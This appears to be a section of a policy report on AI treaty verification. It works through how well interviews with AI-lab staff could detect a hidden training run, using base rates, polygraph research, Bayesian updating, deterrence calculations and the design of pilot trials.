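If inspectors interviewed everyone at the invented lab, they would suspect far more honest people than liars, and could conclude almost nothing about any one suspect. A contradiction that remained after checking would be much stronger evidence. On plausible assumptions, it would raise the chance that the lab was cheating from 10% to about 67%, while finding no contradiction would lower it only to about 8%. The 67% figure depends heavily on how often inspectors fail to clear up an honest mistake, which nobody has measured.

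### Judging all 1,000 employees

Suppose the 20 employees who know about the hidden run all deny it, and the inspectors judge everyone by impression alone. At Bond and DePaulo's average rates, the results would be:

- liars flagged: 20 × 47% = 9.4
- honest staff flagged: 980 × 39% = 382.2
- share of flagged staff who are lying: 9.4 ÷ (9.4 + 382.2) = 2.4%

A person picked at random has a 2% chance of being a liar, so the interviews would have done almost no better than chance. They would also have missed 11 of the 20 liars.

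If the 75.81% accuracy that Mac Giolla and Luke report for observers who knew which cues to look for held for lies and truths alike, the results would be:

- liars flagged: 20 × 75.81% = 15.2
- honest staff flagged: 980 × 24.19% = 237.1
- share of flagged staff who are lying: 15.2 ÷ (15.2 + 237.1) = 6.0%

Inspectors would then have 252 people to follow up, 94% of whom would be honest. If two inspectors spent a day and a half on each person, a team of 20 would need about 38 working days to finish.

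The National Research Council measures this problem by the number of honest people flagged for each liar caught. If p is the share of people who lie, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate:

**honest people flagged per liar caught = (F ÷ H) × (1 − p) ÷ p**

At the invented lab the last part of the formula is 49, because there are 49 honest employees for every liar. With unaided judgement, interviewers would flag about 41 honest people for every liar they catch, and at 76% accuracy they would flag about 16. The Council found that the base rate affects this ratio far more than the test's accuracy does. The ratio is about 1,000 times higher when one person in 1,000 is lying than when one in two is, so a test that helps police with a few suspects can be useless for screening a workforce.

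In the Council's example, 10 of 10,000 government employees are spies, and all 10,000 take a polygraph test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the Council expects in practice. With a "suspicious" threshold, which flags people readily, the test catches eight spies and flags 1,598 loyal employees. With a "friendly" threshold, it catches only two spies but flags only 39 loyal employees. The table applies the same hypothetical test to the invented lab, where liars are 20 times as common.

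| How inspectors judge | Liars flagged, of 20 | Honest staff flagged, of 980 | Share of flagged staff who are lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions alone | 9 | 382 | 2% |
| Observers who know the cues | 15 | 237 | 6% |
| Hypothetical test, suspicious threshold | 16 | 157 | 9% |
| Hypothetical test, friendly threshold | 4 | 4 | 51% |

No interview method is known to be accurate enough to produce the results in the last row, where inspectors would have only eight people to follow up and half of them would be lying.

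A friendly threshold also lets most liars pass, including 16 of the 20 at the invented lab. The Council believed that many officials treated a pass as clearing a person of suspicion. It estimated that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, would probably have passed three tests in 15 years of spying, even without trying to beat them.

False alarms also harm innocent people. The Council cites a commission's finding that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left officers effectively suspended, some for years, with "a devastating effect on morale". The US Department of Energy forbids its contractors to punish anyone solely because of a polygraph result. An AI agreement should have the same rule for interviews.

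### Judging the lab

Inspectors can't identify a violating lab by comparing the number of apparent liars at different labs. With unaided judgement, a compliant lab of 1,000 would produce 390 apparent liars and the invented lab would produce 392, while chance alone would move the count by about 15 either way. At 76% accuracy the expected counts are 242 and 252, a gap still smaller than the usual chance variation.

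Inspectors would do better to look for a checked contradiction. Here that means an answer that conflicts with a record or a colleague's account, and for which a second inspector has looked for an innocent explanation and found none. Assume that:

- 10% of labs are hiding a violation
- 50 interviews produce a checked contradiction at 18% of those labs, the chance of a lead with 20 knowing employees
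- 50 interviews produce one at 1% of compliant labs

Out of 1,000 labs, 100 would then be cheating and 900 complying. Inspectors would find a contradiction at 18 of the cheating labs and 9 of the compliant ones, so a lab with a contradiction would have an 18 in 27 (67%) chance of cheating. They would find no contradiction at 82 cheating labs and 891 compliant ones, so a lab without one would have an 82 in 973 (8.4%) chance of cheating.

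A contradiction is 18 times as likely at a cheating lab as at a compliant one. A round with no contradiction is 0.83 times as likely (82% ÷ 99%), which barely changes the odds that the lab is cheating. The 18% chance of finding a contradiction at a cheating lab is generous, since it assumes that every lead from an employee who knows about the violation survives the check.

The starting figure of 10% is a guess. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them, and that more tracing would probably leave about a million unaccounted for. A run at the draft treaty's ceiling needs only a few hundred chips for about a month, so chip records cannot bring the starting probability close to zero. A state with good intelligence about a particular lab might start with a much higher or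 lower figure.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Chance of cheating after a contradiction | Chance of cheating after none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 8.4% |
| 1% of labs are cheating | 15% | 0.8% |
| 30% of labs are cheating | 89% | 26% |
| Contradictions at 5% of cheating labs | 36% | 9.6% |
| Contradictions at 56% of cheating labs | 86% | 4.7% |
| Contradictions at 0.1% of compliant labs | 95% | 8.4% |
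| Contradictions at 5% of compliant labs | 29% | 8.8% |
| Contradictions at 10% of compliant labs | 17% | 9.2% |

The 5% row for cheating labs is roughly what 50 interviews would achieve if only five people knew of the violation, and the 56% row is what 200 interviews would achieve if 20 knew. At either rate, a round that finds no contradictions is not very reassuring. For such a round to lower the estimated chance of cheating from 10% to 1%, inspectors would have to find contradictions at about 91% of cheating labs.

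The strength of a contradiction as evidence depends at least as much on how often honest labs produce one. If 10% of them did, finding a contradiction would raise the probability of cheating only from 10% to 17%. The assumed rate of 1% is demanding, because over 50 interviews per lab it allows an unexplained contradiction in only about one honest interview in 5,000. If the true figure were one in 1,000, about 5% of honest labs would produce a contradiction, and the probability of cheating after finding one would be 29%.

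False contradictions become more likely as inspectors interview more people. With 200 interviews and one false contradiction per 5,000 honest interviews, inspectors would find contradictions at 56% of cheating labs but also at 4% of compliant ones. If they found a contradiction, the chance that the lab was cheating would be 61%, slightly less than with 50 interviews. If they found none, it would be 4.8%. Extra interviews therefore mostly make finding no contradictions stronger evidence of compliance. To make contradictions stronger evidence of cheating, inspectors should spend the time checking them instead.

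### Mistakes that many people share

The 18% and 56% figures are valid only if employees slip independently of one another, which is unlikely if they share a script. Intimidation also makes their slips less independent, since a threat that keeps one engineer quiet will probably keep her colleagues quiet.

Suppose half of cheating labs prepare their staff so well that nobody ever slips, and that at the other half each knowing employee slips in 40% of interviews. The average is still 20%, as before, but the chance of a lead changes a good deal:

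| Interviews | Chance of a lead if slips are independent | Chance of a lead if half the labs never slip |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18% | 17% |
| 200 | 56% | 41% |
| All 1,000 | 99% | 50% |

Whether staff slip independently of one another hardly matters with 50 interviews, but with all 1,000 it determines how far inspectors can trust a finding of nothing. If slips were independent, interviewing everyone and finding nothing would cut the chance that the lab is cheating from 10% to about 0.2%. If half of cheating labs never slip, the chance would still be about 6%. Repeating the interviews every year would not remove this limit, because inspectors would keep testing the same preparation. They would learn more by interviewing people the lab had not coached.

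One honest mistake can also produce several contradictions. If a scheduler logs its jobs in the wrong time zone, every engineer who remembers the right day will contradict the log. An inspector who treated two such contradictions as separate evidence would multiply the odds of cheating by 18 twice and put the probability at 97%. If both came from the same time-zone error, the second would add nothing and the probability would stay at 67%, or fall to about 10% once somebody noticed the error. Inspectors should count contradictions with the same cause only once.

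Inspectors can share mistakes too. The Council explains that averaging the verdicts of several polygraph examiners cancels out their individual quirks only if they judge independently. Examiners who have seen a colleague's verdict will agree more often and probably be less accurate. Precise scoring instructions can have the same effect if they are wrong, because everyone then makes the same error. For example, if a structured interview's scoring sheet treats short answers as suspicious, five inspectors could all disbelieve the same quiet engineer, and their agreement would seem to confirm the suspicion.

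Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of verification as "largely independent". That seems right for interviews and power sensors, which fail for different reasons. It is less true of interviews and whistleblower programmes, because a lab that picks 20 loyal people and watches them closely weakens both. If neither turns up a violation, the two results are therefore not independent evidence of compliance.

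A search for hardware shows how inspectors benefit when errors are closer to independent. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, considers a violator who splits a run of 10²⁶ FLOP among about 130 sites in the United States, each with 16 chips hidden behind the electricity meter of a larger business. About 235,000 sites could host the chips, but fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site within two years. The same formula gives the chance of interviewing an employee who knows of a violation, but employees, unlike chips, can be coached. Parshall assumes that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips, and that the electricity data are trustworthy, which they might not be if the state were helping to hide the chips.

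Inspections and interviews complement each other. A violator who spreads machines across more sites to avoid inspectors at any one of them gives interviewers more people to find, because every extra site needs a host and someone to repair the machines. Parshall expects about one hands-on repair per site each year.

### When to investigate and when to accuse

A probability of 67% is plenty for a lead, and inspectors should act on it. Whether it justifies anything more depends on the cost of being wrong. Let C be the cost of taking a step against a compliant lab, and M the cost of failing to take it against a cheating one. The step is worth taking when:

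**chance of cheating > C ÷ (C + M)**

If an unnecessary search of a lab's records does a quarter as much harm as missing a violation, inspectors should search once the chance of cheating passes 20%. If a false public accusation does nine times as much harm as waiting for more evidence, they should accuse the lab only when that chance passes 90%. These ratios are illustrative, and governments would disagree about them, but 67% falls between the two thresholds under almost any reasonable choice.

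Baker and colleagues suggest several responses to ambiguous findings that would suit intermediate cases. The verifier could first ask for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts from both sides. It could then focus interviews and technical checks on the suspicious team or building, and later ask for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In an emergency, it could demand that the lab switch off some of its chips during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, to discourage a state from committing many small violations that each look ambiguous. Partial penalties would be risky on interview evidence alone, because penalising every lab with a 67% probability of cheating would punish one compliant lab for every two cheats.

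False accusations would not be rare. Suppose inspectors visit 20 labs in each of ten rounds, and two of the labs are cheating. On average, they would find 3.6 checked contradictions at the cheating labs and 1.8 at the compliant ones. If compliant labs produced contradictions at a rate of 5% per round, inspectors would find an average of 9 there.

A state that wrongly accuses a rival will have more trouble convincing anyone next time, and the accused may stop cooperating. In Iraq the distrust became mutual, and UNMOVIC records that Iraq often said that inspectors would want more whatever it did and that inspections were a pretext for keeping sanctions indefinitely. A government that believes this has little reason to tell the truth. Its officials may also become defensive in interviews, and inspectors may read that as guilt.

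Proof has to convince governments that started with different opinions. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted expects the United States and China to rely on their own analysis as well as the international body's. After the same checked contradiction, a rival that had put the chance of cheating at 30% would raise it to 89%, while an ally that had put it at 1% would raise it to only 15%. To bring the ally to 90%, the accuser would need further independent evidence that is about 50 times as likely to appear at a cheating lab as at a compliant one.

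An inspector's report of a conversation is unlikely to convince an ally. The ally's own experts would need evidence they could examine, such as power readings from a sealed meter, the files of the long computing job, or the chips themselves. An agreement should therefore give inspectors a quick way to follow up a contradiction with a search, such as the challenge inspections in the MIRI draft. If weeks pass before the search, the lab can remove the evidence, leaving only a dispute about what the engineer meant.

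### Deterrence

Interviews might still be worthwhile if they discouraged labs from cheating in the first place. Parshall uses a standard result from the theory of inspections, in which a rational violator cheats only if:

**chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)**

To deter a violation, the penalty must be at least (1 − P) ÷ P times the gain, where P is the chance of being caught. If interviews were the only check and P were 18%, the penalty would have to be 4.6 times the gain. If inspectors could prove only half of their leads, P would be 9% and the penalty would have to be ten times the gain. Parshall adds that a violator who expects great benefits from a frontier model will accept more risk, so inspectors should aim for a higher chance of detection. Other states might be unable to credibly threaten a penalty large enough to deter a government that expected AI to give it a decisive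 military advantage.

False accusations weaken deterrence further, because a state that risks punishment anyway has less to lose by cheating. If compliant labs suffer the same penalty with probability f, the minimum penalty needed to deter cheating becomes (1 − P) ÷ (P − f) times the gain. At a P of 18%, that is 4.6 times the gain with no false accusations, 4.8 times with an f of 1%, and more than ten times with an f of 10%.

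Deterrence depends on the chance of detection that the violator perceives, which may be higher than the real one. The Council thought polygraph screening probably deterred some spies even though it caught few, and that it would deter more if nobody knew exactly where the threshold was. But it noted how little scientific evidence there was on deterrence. An AI lab can also do the arithmetic in this section, so it may not overestimate its chance of being caught.

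UNMOVIC offers some evidence from the field. Iraq halted hidden missile projects in the early 1990s once long-term monitoring was fully working, and resumed forbidden missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when the inspectors were away. Hussein Kamel and other senior Iraqis said the inspections had deterred them. But the inspectors were also backed by sanctions and the threat of force, so it is impossible to say how much the interviews contributed.

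### What trials would have to measure

Most of the uncertainty here comes from numbers that an experiment could estimate. Organisers could run mock projects like those suggested for testing lie-detection software, in which several teams hide a project and several hide nothing, without telling the inspectors how many teams are in each group. Baker and colleagues want pilot programmes for verification, followed by red teaming, in which experts try to defeat the system. Their published list of open research problems leaves out interviews and the other methods that rely on people, partly because their work was unclassified.

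Rounds with honest teams matter as much as rounds with cheating ones, because inspectors need them to estimate how often compliant labs produce a checked contradiction. That rate is the most important figure, but it would be hard to estimate precisely. To show with 95% confidence that it is no more than 1%, inspectors would have to complete about 300 honest rounds without a single checked contradiction, or 15,000 interviews at 50 per round. After 20 such rounds, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, and at that rate a contradiction would raise the chance of cheating only from 10% to about 13%.

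Organisers could test the checking stage more easily by planting 300 innocent mismatches in the records, such as a wrong time zone or a renamed account, and counting how many the inspectors failed to explain. If the inspectors explained all 300, the failure rate would probably be below 1% per mismatch. An honest round with five mismatches would then lead to a false contradiction at most about 5% of the time, which is a loose bound but much better than a guess.

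Twenty cheating teams would give only a rough hit rate. If inspectors found contradictions at four of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. The trial would give better evidence on whether contradictions cluster in a few teams. If most came from two or three badly prepared teams, interviewing more people at a well-prepared lab would achieve little. The organisers should therefore recruit more teams rather than larger ones.

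A trial should also measure how much interviews add to other evidence. The Council found no study that had directly measured how much polygraph tests improved on background checks and other sources. One group of inspectors could judge each team from its records alone, and another from the same records plus 50 interviews. If both groups reached the same verdicts, the interviews would have added nothing to them, even if the interviewers had spotted many liars.

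The organisers should ask inspectors to write down a probability that each team is cheating before they learn the truth, then check whether about 70% of the teams rated at 70% were cheating. They should also report each inspector's first verdict separately, as Brennen and Magnussen recommend for laboratory studies, since a real inspector might visit only one lab.
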